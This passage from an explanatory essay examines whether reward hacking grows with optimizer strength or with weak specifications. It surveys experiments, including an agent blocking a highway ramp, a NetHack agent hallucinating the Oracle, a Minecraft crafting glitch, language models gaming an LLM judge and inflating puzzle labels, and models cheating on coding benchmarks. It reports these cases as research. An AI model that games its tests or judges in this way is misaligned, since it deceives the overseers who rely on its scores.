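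Wang and Huang also consider agents that use tools, such as search engines or code interpreters. They assume that every tool adds at least one quality to check, and that a fixed share of tool pairs each add another, such as whether the agent passed one tool's output correctly to the next. Because T tools form T(T − 1)/2 pairs, the number of qualities grows at least on the order of T². Wang and Huang prove that if evaluators' budgets grow more slowly than T², the share of qualities evaluators cover shrinks toward zero.

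Suppose that one pair of tools in five matters and that a team can run five checks per tool (both figures are invented). With 10 tools there are 19 qualities to check and 50 checks, enough to cover them all. With 100 tools there are 1,090 qualities and 500 checks, so coverage falls to 46 percent. With 1,000 tools there are about 100,900 qualities, and coverage is 5 percent. On this account, the team can maintain coverage only by increasing evaluation quadratically, which Wang and Huang consider unsustainable.

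They answer the objection that evaluators could judge the whole task with one overall score. They argue that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, so it discards nearly all of the information about quality. But in their own model the designer's objective is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and a score equal to that sum would distort nothing. The theorem depends on the score giving no weight to some qualities. Whether evaluators can avoid that is an empirical question, and a hard one when nobody can list the qualities.

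New tools change the environment as well as the agent's abilities, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger optimizer on an unchanged specification. Wang and Huang propose a cleaner test, which they leave for future work. Researchers would give the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measure whether quality falls in unscored dimensions.

### Loopholes that training never reaches

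A theorem in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. It covers policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, which raise the probability of outputs that score above average. Suppose one copy of a model is trained on the true reward and another on a proxy that misjudges certain outputs. If the starting model was very unlikely to produce those outputs, the two trained models stay close together.

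Shang and colleagues prove this even for an idealized learner that sees the effect of every possible output at every step, so the result doesn't depend on the fact that training can't reward an output the model never tries. Each output's influence on training is proportional to its probability, so an output that starts out rare has too little influence to become common in the time available. Errors on common outputs can also be harmless if the mistaken score is lower than the average score at the start, because training generally moves away from such outputs anyway.

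So a specification can contain a serious loophole that training does not exploit. The protection depends heavily on how long training lasts, though. In the theorem, the combined starting probability of the misjudged outputs must not exceed

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

where ε is the permitted gap between the two trained models, Δ the largest error in the reward, B the length of the numerical vectors that represent outputs, and T the training time. Take ε = 0.01 and set Δ and B to 1. For T = 1, the theorem covers loopholes that the starting model uses less than about once in a million attempts. For T = 2, it covers only those rarer than about four in 100 billion. A rarer loophole may be needed for the guarantee than for actual safety, because the formula is a sufficient condition and not a threshold at which gaming begins.

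The proof applies to a simplified model with a single prompt, exact calculations instead of samples, and a softmax policy whose scores are linear in its parameters. Within those limits, it shows why a loophole might go unused, which the existence theorems do not explain, and why the same loophole might come into use with longer training.

### Four ways to make an agent stronger

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt ran the first systematic experiments on this question in 2022. They used four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in road traffic, setting public health rules during a pandemic, dosing insulin for a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxies by hand. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced a consideration with a related quantity, and some measured the right thing over too small an area or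 too short a time.

Pan and colleagues then made agents more capable by giving them larger neural networks, finer control over their actions, less noisy observations, or more training time. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a certain point, which the researchers call a phase transition.

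In one traffic task, the true objective was a short average journey and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway normally. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their car on the entry ramp and blocked everyone behind it, which kept the highway clear. This can score well because faster traffic on the highway can outweigh the stopped cars in the average. Suppose 100 cars all drive at 20 meters per second, so the average speed is 20. If 10 of them stand still on the ramp and the other 90 drive at 30, the average rises to 27, but 10 drivers never arrive.

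A team that had tested this proxy only with small networks would have found nothing wrong. Sudden shifts are therefore a particular problem for the specifier reading, because testing a weaker agent may give no warning about a slightly stronger one. Skalse and colleagues point out that other researchers found similar curves in 2018 with rewards learned from people, where the proxy and true rewards rose together before the true one collapsed. They also mention HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers had used for years. In 2021, researchers tuned a learning algorithm's settings more thoroughly without changing the task, and the robot learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator.

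Pan and colleagues built every proxy to be flawed, so their experiments don't show what happens to a careful specification. The results support the weak form of the optimizer reading but don't settle the strong form.

### How a true score rises and falls

The other well-known experiments of 2022 concern language models. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI studied training on human feedback, in which the reward itself comes from a trained model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model to raise

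(expected score) − τ · (KL divergence from the starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's, and τ sets the strength of the penalty on that movement. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the model may drift from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

Gao and colleagues wanted to see how the true reward changes along the way, but asking people to judge answers at every stage is expensive. So they let one large reward model stand in for the people. It labeled the training data for smaller proxy reward models, and they could then consult it as often as they liked to see whether the answers were really getting better. They expressed distance d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that, under reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the true score, measured as the gain over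 the starting model:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The first term, αd, is the gain the proxy delivers while it still tracks the true reward, and the second, βd log d, is the loss from optimizing its errors. To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1

The slope is positive before this point and negative after it, so the true score peaks there. Substituting this value into the formula gives a peak height of β · e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β. This point is always e (about 2.7) times as far from the start as the peak.

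A larger reward model lowered β, while Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size. The values below are invented, with α = 1, to show how the peak moves:

| β | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
| 0.25 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 54.6 |

Halving β moves the peak more than seven times as far out, because β is in the exponent. A somewhat better reward model could therefore tolerate much more optimization, which supports the view that working on the specification helps. But as long as β is above zero, the peak stays at a finite distance, so a strong enough optimizer would still pass it. The formula alone doesn't show whether any optimizer would get that far in practice. It fits the distances that Gao and colleagues tested, but it could be badly wrong further out.

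Unlike the recorded cases, this experiment varied both specification effort (the size of the reward model) and optimization pressure (the model's distance from its starting point). Gao and colleagues also trained a larger language model on the same reward models. It gained less from the training because it was better to begin with, but its true score peaked at about the same distance as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and true scores was very similar. Unlike in the road traffic task, the larger agent did not exploit the specification more. One possible reason is that exploitation depends on distance, so size would matter only if it took the model further from its starting point.

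The method of optimization also affects how far a model can move from its starting point. In best-of-n selection, the KL divergence from the starting model cannot exceed log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Wahi takes from work published in 2025. The limit is 1.8 for 16 draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million. Selection therefore moves away from the starting model slowly, even with a huge budget, whereas reinforcement learning without a penalty has no such limit.

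Later researchers have also found that the true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. According to Wahi, a 2025 study of inference-time optimization identified conditions under which it improves throughout, declines from the beginning, or declines and then recovers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses the experiments by Gao and colleagues alongside proposals to limit optimization power, including one by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Limiting optimization is a natural response when the true reward peaks and then falls, but a team that can't measure the true reward doesn't know where the peak is.

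### The Oracle in NetHack

Games provide some natural experiments, in which researchers tried a new kind of agent on an old task. The NetHack software includes a task with a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. Agents that began from scratch almost never reached her. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of short messages from recorded games, such as a message that a door has opened, and asked which it preferred. They used its answers to train a second reward that encouraged promising events, and added it to the reward for the task.

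The software credited the agent with reaching the Oracle in 40 percent of attempts, according to Dharna and colleagues, or about 30 percent, according to the 2023 version of the researchers' own paper. But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate it and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. Then it stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle. The software declared the task complete because it checked only whether a neighboring character looked like the Oracle.

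The faulty check had been in the software from the start, and an agent trained on the task reward alone did not discover the trick. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers guessed the added reward made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. This is probably the best case for treating specification gaming as a property of optimizers, since the loophole was harmless for years and then misled a team that wasn't looking for it.

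It is not quite a clean case, because the researchers had changed the reward by adding a second one. Each reward alone led to sensible behavior, and they attribute the failure to combining the two, which they call "misalignment by composition". Klissarov and colleagues also repeated the training with a reworded prompt for Llama 2 that meant nearly the same thing, and that agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. Both agents used the same learning algorithm and language model, so whether the agent gamed the check depended on a small change in guidance and not on strength alone. In a version of the task that ignores success during hallucination, the method still worked, though less often.

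Researchers kept using the original task. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) mentions that agents can solve it by reward hacking but includes it because the reward is still very hard to reach.

### A simple search and an old game

In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter tested a plain evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s, on Atari games. Many groups had already trained agents on the same games with the same scoring. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colors and avoiding enemies. One evolved agent stopped changing the cubes and instead lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid after it. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, so it could do the same thing again. Another agent finished the first level and then hopped around in a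 seemingly random way. The cubes began to blink, the game did not move on to the next level, and the score climbed toward a million, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

The Q*bert result fits the idea that a loophole can go unused until the right kind of search finds it. It fits less well with the idea that the right search is the strongest one, because the evolution strategy that found the loophole was simpler than many methods researchers had already tried. The strategy changes all of a network's parameters at random, so it tries different behaviors from a method that adjusts one action at a time. If different searches find different loopholes, a specification that has survived one strong optimizer may still be gamed by a weaker one of another type.

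### The Minecraft agent that crafted for real

The opposite happened in OpenAI's Minecraft project, which Bowen Baker and colleagues published in 2022. Their agents first learned to imitate people from a large collection of online gameplay videos, then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for items on the way to a diamond, such as a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. But Minecraft had a glitch. If a player clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory although the player had never made it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it.

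An agent that had learned from the full range of videos found the glitch and collected the reward for a crafting table it didn't have. It could not make a pickaxe without a real table, so it got no further. Dharna and colleagues describe a second agent, which started from a model that had also trained on videos of the first few minutes of play, when people nearly always gather wood and make basic tools. The reward and the glitch were the same, but this agent did not fake its crafting.

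Baker and colleagues suspected that the second agent was better at crafting. Greater skill could remove the incentive to fake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a table earns 1 point and the items made with it earn another 10. An agent that succeeds at real crafting 20 percent of the time, and can then use the table 1 percent of the time, earns 0.2 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.22 on average. If faking earns the table's 1 point 90 percent of the time, it averages 0.9, so the agent learns to fake. An agent that crafts successfully 80 percent of the time, and then uses the table half the time, averages 0.8 × (1 + 5) = 4.8, so it does better by crafting than by faking.

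So a more capable agent may game a specification less, which is a problem for the claim that stronger optimizers game more. But this result depends on how this reward was designed. The designers had put larger rewards behind the honest route, and the glitch produced nothing the agent could use there. In the boat race, a more skilled agent would have had no such reason to stop circling. The case is also consistent with Shang and colleagues' proof that a model's initial behavior influences which reward errors affect it.

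### Language models as optimizers and as judges

When a language model is the judge, all of its weaknesses become part of the specification. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated search revised a language model's instructions but not its weights. The model's task was to identify defects and explain them, and a second model judged the explanations. One revision raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary the judge favored, but the share of reported defects that were correct did not change. Once such a trick is in the instructions, it applies to every future task that uses them.

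Dharna and colleagues report a similar case from ACES, a system meant to build a collection of programming puzzles covering every combination of skills. One language model writes the puzzles and another labels the skills they require. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the writing model began to put long comments at the top of simple, unrelated programs, saying that they required advanced skills. The labeling model repeated these claims, so the collection appeared to become more varied. This behavior appeared after the researchers gave the system a poorer starting point, without making the writing model stronger.

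Neither case compares a weaker and a stronger model under the same judge, so they can't show how gaming grows with capability, but they do show that recent models exploit ordinary specifications outside games. Developers would like to know in advance which errors in a reward matter. The standard way to grade a reward model is to count how often it ranks two answers correctly, which treats every mistake as equally bad. Shang and colleagues devised measures that give more weight to the mistakes that training is likely to act on, and tested them with language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. These measures usually predicted the trained model's quality better than the standard one did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Even with a fixed reward and a known starting model, it is hard to tell beforehand which errors an optimizer will exploit.

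## The same task with a more careful specification

Researchers saw the blocked highway ramp and the hallucinated Oracle when they changed the optimizer. The opposite experiment is to keep the task and specify it more carefully. For a few games, people did most of the work of specification long ago.

### Games with complete rules

Search programs have surpassed the best human players of chess and Go and found new ways to play well. The AlphaGo move that professionals took for a mistake was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver of the AlphaGo team says that Go players learn to play it only on the third or fourth line. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people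 had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favor of its own, which Go players now study. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat champions with large bets that top players did not make at the time.

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimization process produces both breakthroughs like these and exploits. If so, which one results depends on what the score rewards, and few tasks can be scored as exactly as Go.

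Go has other advantages besides exact rules. A program can train on the real game, because Go played inside a computer is still Go, whereas a simulated robot only approximates a real one. Players who badly wanted to win have also spent centuries testing the rules for weaknesses, while a reward for walking has had no comparable testing. Go forbids a player to recapture a stone immediately if that would restore the previous position, and chess lets a player claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. Both rules limit endless repetition, which the boat exploited in its lagoon.

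Even when a game's rules are complete, though, a player can exploit the software around it. Lehman and colleagues describe a student competition in five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, in which one evolved player made moves extremely far from all the others. The opposing programs ran out of memory trying to store the enormous board, so they crashed and lost.

### Machines that write rewards

Robot control is much further from the ideal of Go, but refining the specification now takes little effort because a language model can write and revise the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, compares six published methods that use language models this way. The comparison, called BIRD, covers 21 simulated tasks, from opening a window with a robot arm to making a humanoid walk.

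In a typical method, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but not the task's original reward. It writes eight reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy on each one, keeps the reward whose policy did best, and gives the language model a report on the training. The model then revises the reward. After five rounds, the system has trained 40 policies.

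The wording of a reward matters a great deal even when nothing games it. In one run, the language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm, and the same learning algorithm trained on each for a million steps. The success rates of the resulting policies ranged from zero to 89 percent.

Further rounds brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, such as points for reaching plus points for lifting, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts the weights. They also measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reward that came with the task, where 0 means that both favor the same policies and about 0.7 means that they are unrelated. On the robot arm tasks, the distance started at about 0.2 or 0.3 and rose slightly over five rounds. Of 40 combinations of method and task, it fell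 significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. The policies still improved, so the search was finding rewards that were easier to learn from rather than closer copies of the original.

More careful specification might still do better than this, since adjusting weights for five rounds is a narrow kind of effort. A team that had run out of ideas about weights could still consult an expert, as the tokamak team did by accident. More rounds did help on some of the harder tasks. With the total fixed at 16 rewards, writing them all at once and revising them in turn gave similar results on seven of ten robot arm tasks. On the other three, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results.

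The researchers also tried 30 changes to the procedure, many of them their own ideas, and only four clearly helped. In one set of experiments, they checked before training that each new reward function gave an expert's demonstration a higher score than random movement. The check rejected none of roughly 600 reward functions, apparently because language models no longer make mistakes that crude.

### Who checks the checker

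On the humanoid tasks, four of the six methods ranked each new reward in their search by how well the policy trained on it scored on the reward that shipped with the tasks. This makes the search an optimizer too, with the shipped reward as its specification. The search can't correct a flaw in that reward, and it may well select for policies that exploit the flaw.

To check the scores, two of the authors rated 67 video clips of policies learned on the humanoid walking and crawling tasks. They judged whether the robot had done the task and whether it had done it in the way they expected. Nine of the policies earned more than 75 percent of the shipped reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs frantically.

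Reinforcement learning might tend to produce odd movements, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backward and one that rocks in place. Both earned rewards comparable to those of the learned policies, which shows that the loophole was in the reward and could be used without a learning algorithm. The reward for walking, as the paper summarizes it, multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed and low effort. It has no term for which way the robot faces or whether it uses its legs.

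The scripts support the specifier reading in one respect, because they show that a person can find the flaw without a training run. But the researchers wrote them after watching trained policies misbehave, and the specialists who built the benchmark had released the reward without fixing the flaw.

The ratings have weaknesses. Both raters knew what the study was for, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. On clips they both rated, they agreed fairly well on whether the robot had done the task (a rank correlation of 0.83) and less well on whether it looked natural (0.54). On the humanoid tasks, they gave the lowest naturalness rating 70 times out of 73, so the nine high scorers don't stand out as stranger than the rest. They do show that a policy could score well without walking or crawling as people do.

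The raters mostly thought that the humanoids had not done the task at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave an average of 0.10 for completion, while the average score from the shipped reward was 0.33. They therefore objected to more than an odd gait, which might not be gaming by itself, since AlphaGo's best-known move also looked wrong to experts.

The consequences would have been worse with a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the task's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The same set of tasks includes a second reward meant to represent human preferences. The policy did poorly on it, so a team that checked both scores would have had a warning.

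Scores and ratings agreed much better on the robot arm tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78, against 0.26 for the humanoids. A drawer is either open or shut, so a simple check captures most of what people want from a robot that opens drawers. Across all the tasks, the raters thought 75 clips showed the task mostly or fully done, and judged 11 of these (15 percent) clearly unnatural.

Two of the methods in the study, one of them new, replace the benchmark's score with a model that judges the robot's performance from video frames. This judge was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On the best policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. As a search runs longer, it chooses among better policies, so it relies on the judge most where the judge is least accurate. People also noticed that the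 judge had rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and had those clips rendered again.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Another approach is to keep a flawed reward and correct it where it misleads the agent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tests this on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a small grid world in which an agent should water tomatoes. In the grid world, a sprinkler makes the tomatoes look watered when they are not, and the flawed reward is based on how they look.

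The method trains an agent on the written reward, then compares its behavior with that of a reference policy, which may be quite poor. Someone says which of two attempts is better. The method then learns a correction g, so that

repaired reward = written reward + g

and repeats the process with an agent trained on the repaired reward. The difficulty is that many different corrections fit the same answers. An invented example with four options shows why the choice among them matters:

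| Option | Written reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B (the reference policy's choice) | 5 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 10 |

The agent picks A, and the judge prefers B. One correction raises B above 10. The agent then copies the reference policy forever and never tries D. The other lowers A below 5, after which D has the highest reward and the agent picks it, which is the best choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favor the second kind of correction by minimizing

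(disagreement with the judge's answers) + λ₁ · (average g² where the written reward ranked the pair correctly) + λ₂ · (average g² on the preferred attempt where it ranked the pair wrongly)

The second term leaves the reward alone where it already works. The third discourages raising the reward for the attempt the judge preferred, so the method mostly lowers the reward for the other attempt. The method can still miss the best option. If C were really worth 12, the agent would settle on D, the judge would prefer D to B, and the method would make no further corrections.

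In each round, the researchers compared every sampled attempt from one policy with every sampled attempt from the other. This came to 361 comparisons (19 × 19) per round for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. After two rounds, the repaired reward gave better results than every alternative on three of the four tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward entirely from comparisons and keeping the agent's behavior close to the reference policy. The repaired reward's final results matched or beat all of them on every task.

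Learning from comparisons alone created a new loophole in the grid world. Attempts that visited more tomatoes were always better, so after about 1,800 comparisons the learned reward gave the agent credit whenever it stood on a tomato, and the agent stayed on one tomato. The true reward gives credit only for the first visit. The comparisons were correct, but they didn't show whether a second visit was worth anything. The boat race had the same kind of loophole, but there a person wrote the reward.

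Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new agents on the repaired rewards, some of them for much longer than the agents used in the repair. Like the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this varies both the specification and the optimization pressure. Longer training gave the same or better results on traffic and the pandemic, but on insulin the results eventually got worse. The researchers advise training new agents for as long as the agents used in the repair. One of the three repairs tested this way therefore held only up to a certain amount of optimization. This gives some support to the optimizer reading, although another round of comparisons with the longer-trained agent might have repaired the reward again.

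These results depend on an unusually good judge. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, with some random error. The results got worse when the researchers doubled the noise in the grid world, which meant that a pair the judge would have ranked correctly 90 percent of the time was ranked correctly only 75 percent of the time. Human judges also make systematic errors, like the people who thought a robot hand in front of a camera was holding an object. The original reward also has to be reasonably good. Starting from a random reward, the method did not reach near-optimal behavior in the grid world. The hand-written rewards were badly flawed, but they contained information that the comparisons alone could not easily replace.

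### A reward as evidence

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a learning system treat a written reward as evidence of intent, and they worked out how a robot could do this. In their example, an engineer named Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. Her test maps contain no lava, and her reward doesn't account for it. When the robot later encounters lava, it drives in if it takes the reward literally.

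Their alternative turns designers' habit of writing rewards for the scenarios they have in mind into a formula:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is the true value of the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β expresses how competent the designer is. Suppose that the true reward for touching lava could be −10, 0 or +10. On maps without lava, the same written reward is equally good in all three cases, so Alice's choice says nothing about which is right. A robot that knows this and plans cautiously goes around the lava. In the experiments, it did so even when the designer had given it no way of recognizing lava as a separate type of terrain.

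The same idea can help the specifier. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the program search for new situations in which the current reward is most likely to be wrong. The program shows these to the designer, who revises the reward. In a simplified task where a car merges into the left lane, this improved the reward faster than ordinary revision. The method might also have helped the participants in the study by Booth and colleagues who never saw food and water in opposite corners. But the program can only propose situations that its simulator contains, so it will miss any circumstance that nobody modeled.

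Caution about unfamiliar situations can also discourage good solutions. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent against the worst reward that still has a given correlation r with the written one, measured on the behavior of a trusted reference policy. Their formula penalizes the agent for moving away from that behavior. The penalty's weight relative to the written reward is √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 0.5 when r is 0.9 and about 1.7 when r is 0.5. The less a specifier trusts the reward, the closer the agent stays to what people already do. The penalty helps prevent a boat from circling forever, but it would also have discouraged a shoulder hit on the fifth line.

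### What expert audits found

Small research teams ran the robot studies. Language model benchmarks show what better-funded specifiers achieve, since their makers have strong reasons to get them right and other people check their work.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model changes the code, and tests check whether the change is correct. The set is called "Verified" because people had already checked the problems. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). That is about 82 problems, or at least about 16 percent of the whole set. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, and found flaws in about 30 percent of its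 731 tasks.

Mathematics should be easier, since an answer is either right or wrong. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version, released in June 2026, that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

Most of these percentages don't measure loopholes, so they make careful specification look more hopeless than it is. A loophole is a test that accepts a wrong answer, which raises the score of work that fails the real task. A test that rejects a right answer is an error that lowers the score of honest work. For example, if a task asks for a function that sorts names, tests that require a particular spelling of an error message the task never mentions will reject good programs. If the tests try only one list of names, a program that always prints that list in order will pass.

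OpenAI chose its 138 problems because models failed them. That makes the sample useful for finding tests that reject right answers but poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong ones, since those are among the problems that models pass. An audit for loopholes would start with the passing solutions and check whether the programs work. The 59.4 percent figure therefore gives much information about how often experts make mistakes but very little about how often an optimizer could exploit them.

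The two kinds of flaw can still interact when developers train a model on a test. If a faulty test gives the honest solution zero points, almost any trick that passes will score higher. A task with both an error and a small loophole may therefore teach a model to cheat, while the same loophole in a sound task might go unused because solving the problem scores just as well.

OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training. A model that remembers a fix can pass the test without being able to work it out, so the score no longer measures what it should. More careful tests would not have prevented this, because the flaw arose from the problems being public.

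Developers are also more likely to complain about a test that rejects their model's correct answer than to investigate a weak test that their model passes. Repairs made after complaints will therefore remove such errors faster than loopholes, and a benchmark can become more accurate for honest work while staying just as easy to game.

### How to score a cheat

A specifier who notices the gaming still has to decide what to do with the result. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reported in a June 2026 post that the time horizon it measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and that it did not consider the figures robust.

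How cheating is scored can have a large effect on the results. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, cheating in three and failing in three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40 percent and the time horizon is below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the time horizon is above eight hours. If the three cheating attempts are left out, the rate is four in seven, or 57 percent.

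Each of these rules can mislead. Counting the cheats as failures assumes the model could not have done those tasks honestly, but it may have cheated because cheating was quicker. Counting them as successes gives credit for work nobody would accept. Dropping them assumes the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not have solved. METR could learn more by closing the loophole and running those tasks again, but that takes time, and the model may find another loophole. Under all three rules, an attempt that games the test without anyone noticing counts as a success.

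## What the two readings predict for better-resourced specification

Most of the recorded cases come from small teams with little at stake, so it isn't obvious what they imply for a company that spends millions on reward functions, simulators and tests. How that company should spend its money depends on which reading is right.

If the strong specifier reading is right, hurried experiments are a poor guide to careful projects. Gaming falls as money pays for more expert advice, longer trial runs and outside audits, and as teams learn from each other's mistakes. The company should work on a specification until new loopholes become rare, and can then train stronger models on it without much worry. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose institutions that would help. Designers of a reinforcement learning system would maintain a document stating what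 they reward, which measures they considered and when they will revise their choices. Outside auditors could check it, and people could challenge it in court. In safety-critical fields, Gilbert and colleagues want public authorities to certify algorithm designers much as they certify civil engineers. The comparison is limited because an optimizer can search for flaws in its specification, unlike the wind and traffic that a bridge must withstand.

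If the strong optimizer reading is right, spending on specification has to keep growing with the strength of the optimizer. Wang and Huang predict a "Red Queen effect", after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run just to stay in place. Developers keep training good habits into their models, but new tools keep adding qualities that nobody scores. A company that believes this should tie its specification budget to its training budget, and hold back training when it can't pay for the checks.

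On the incompleteness reading, the value of extra money depends on the task. A large budget may buy a nearly perfect test for a program that sorts names, but a much less complete one for a program that runs a clinic. Gilbert and colleagues add two reasons why even careful designers can leave a reward incomplete. In traffic or social media, people have competing interests, so choosing a reward often amounts to choosing a public policy. A deployed system also changes its surroundings. A video app that rewards watch time may lead creators to make more outrageous videos, and a reward that suited the old videos may not suit the new ones. In that case, the company should keep some of its budget for revising the reward after launch.

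### The toy model over several years

In the toy model, a search finds each of N loopholes with probability p. Write λ for the expected number it finds, N × p. When p is small, the chance of gaming is approximately

1 − e^(−λ)

The table follows two teams that start with λ = 0.1, which gives a 10 percent chance of gaming. The example assumes that better optimizers quadruple p every year. Each year, one team halves the loopholes in its specifications, and the other cuts its own to a tenth. All the rates are invented.

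| Year | λ, loopholes halve | Chance of gaming | λ, loopholes fall tenfold | Chance of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.016 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 55% | 0.006 | 0.6% |

After three years, the first team has closed seven of every eight loopholes. An audit that counted loopholes would show improvement, but the team's agents game more than five times as often as before. Each year multiplies λ by the factor by which p grows divided by the factor by which N falls, which is 4/2 for the first team and 4/10 for the second. Gaming holds steady if a team cuts its loopholes fourfold each year. Both strong readings therefore rest on assumptions about the ratio of these two rates, and none of the studies described so far measured either rate over several years.

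The approximation is slightly too low when p is large. If the first team began with 40 loopholes and p = 0.0025, it has 5 loopholes and p = 0.16 after three years, and the exact formula gives 58 percent rather than the approximate 55.

A more serious omission is that patching removes the easiest loopholes first, because testers run into those first. Suppose λ = 0.1 comes from one loophole with p = 0.05 and fifty with p = 0.001. Closing the easy one halves λ but removes only 2 percent of the loopholes. It takes about 14 test runs to have an even chance of exposing that one, and about 693 to expose half of the other fifty. So early patching produces large gains, and a team that extrapolates from them will be too optimistic about the next halving.

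The model also assumes that patches, new tools and new tasks never create new loopholes. It includes how often gaming happens but not how much damage it does, even though a 2 percent chance of wrecking a reactor is worse than a 55 percent chance of a boat going in circles.

The same assumptions also lead to a more hopeful result. Let a team test with the search it will later use, run it n times, and close every loophole that turns up. A loophole survives the tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected number found on the next run. This product is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), and it never exceeds 0.37/n. An easy loophole rarely survives testing, and a hard one rarely matters afterward. After n tests, then,

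λ ≤ 0.37 × N/n

however strong the search is. With 20 loopholes, 74 test runs bring λ down to 0.1 or less, and nobody has to foresee anything. The guarantee lapses if the team switches to a stronger search without repeating the tests.

That is a good argument for the specifier reading in fast simulations, where 74 runs may take a weekend, but few developers could pay for 74 full training runs of a large language model. The argument also requires the team to notice every exploit and to survive it.

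### Failures that people notice and survive

Bad work often passes the same tests as good work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a check on 873 recorded attempts from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. In 19.4 percent of them, about 169 attempts, the program passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation the task described. Some of these were probably honest mistakes, but training rewards a mistake and a trick alike if both pass. A team that looked only at the test results would have found nothing to patch.

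If testers notice one exploit in five, the limit on λ becomes five times as high, so they need five times as many runs for the same guarantee. If they never notice a certain kind of exploit, more runs don't help.

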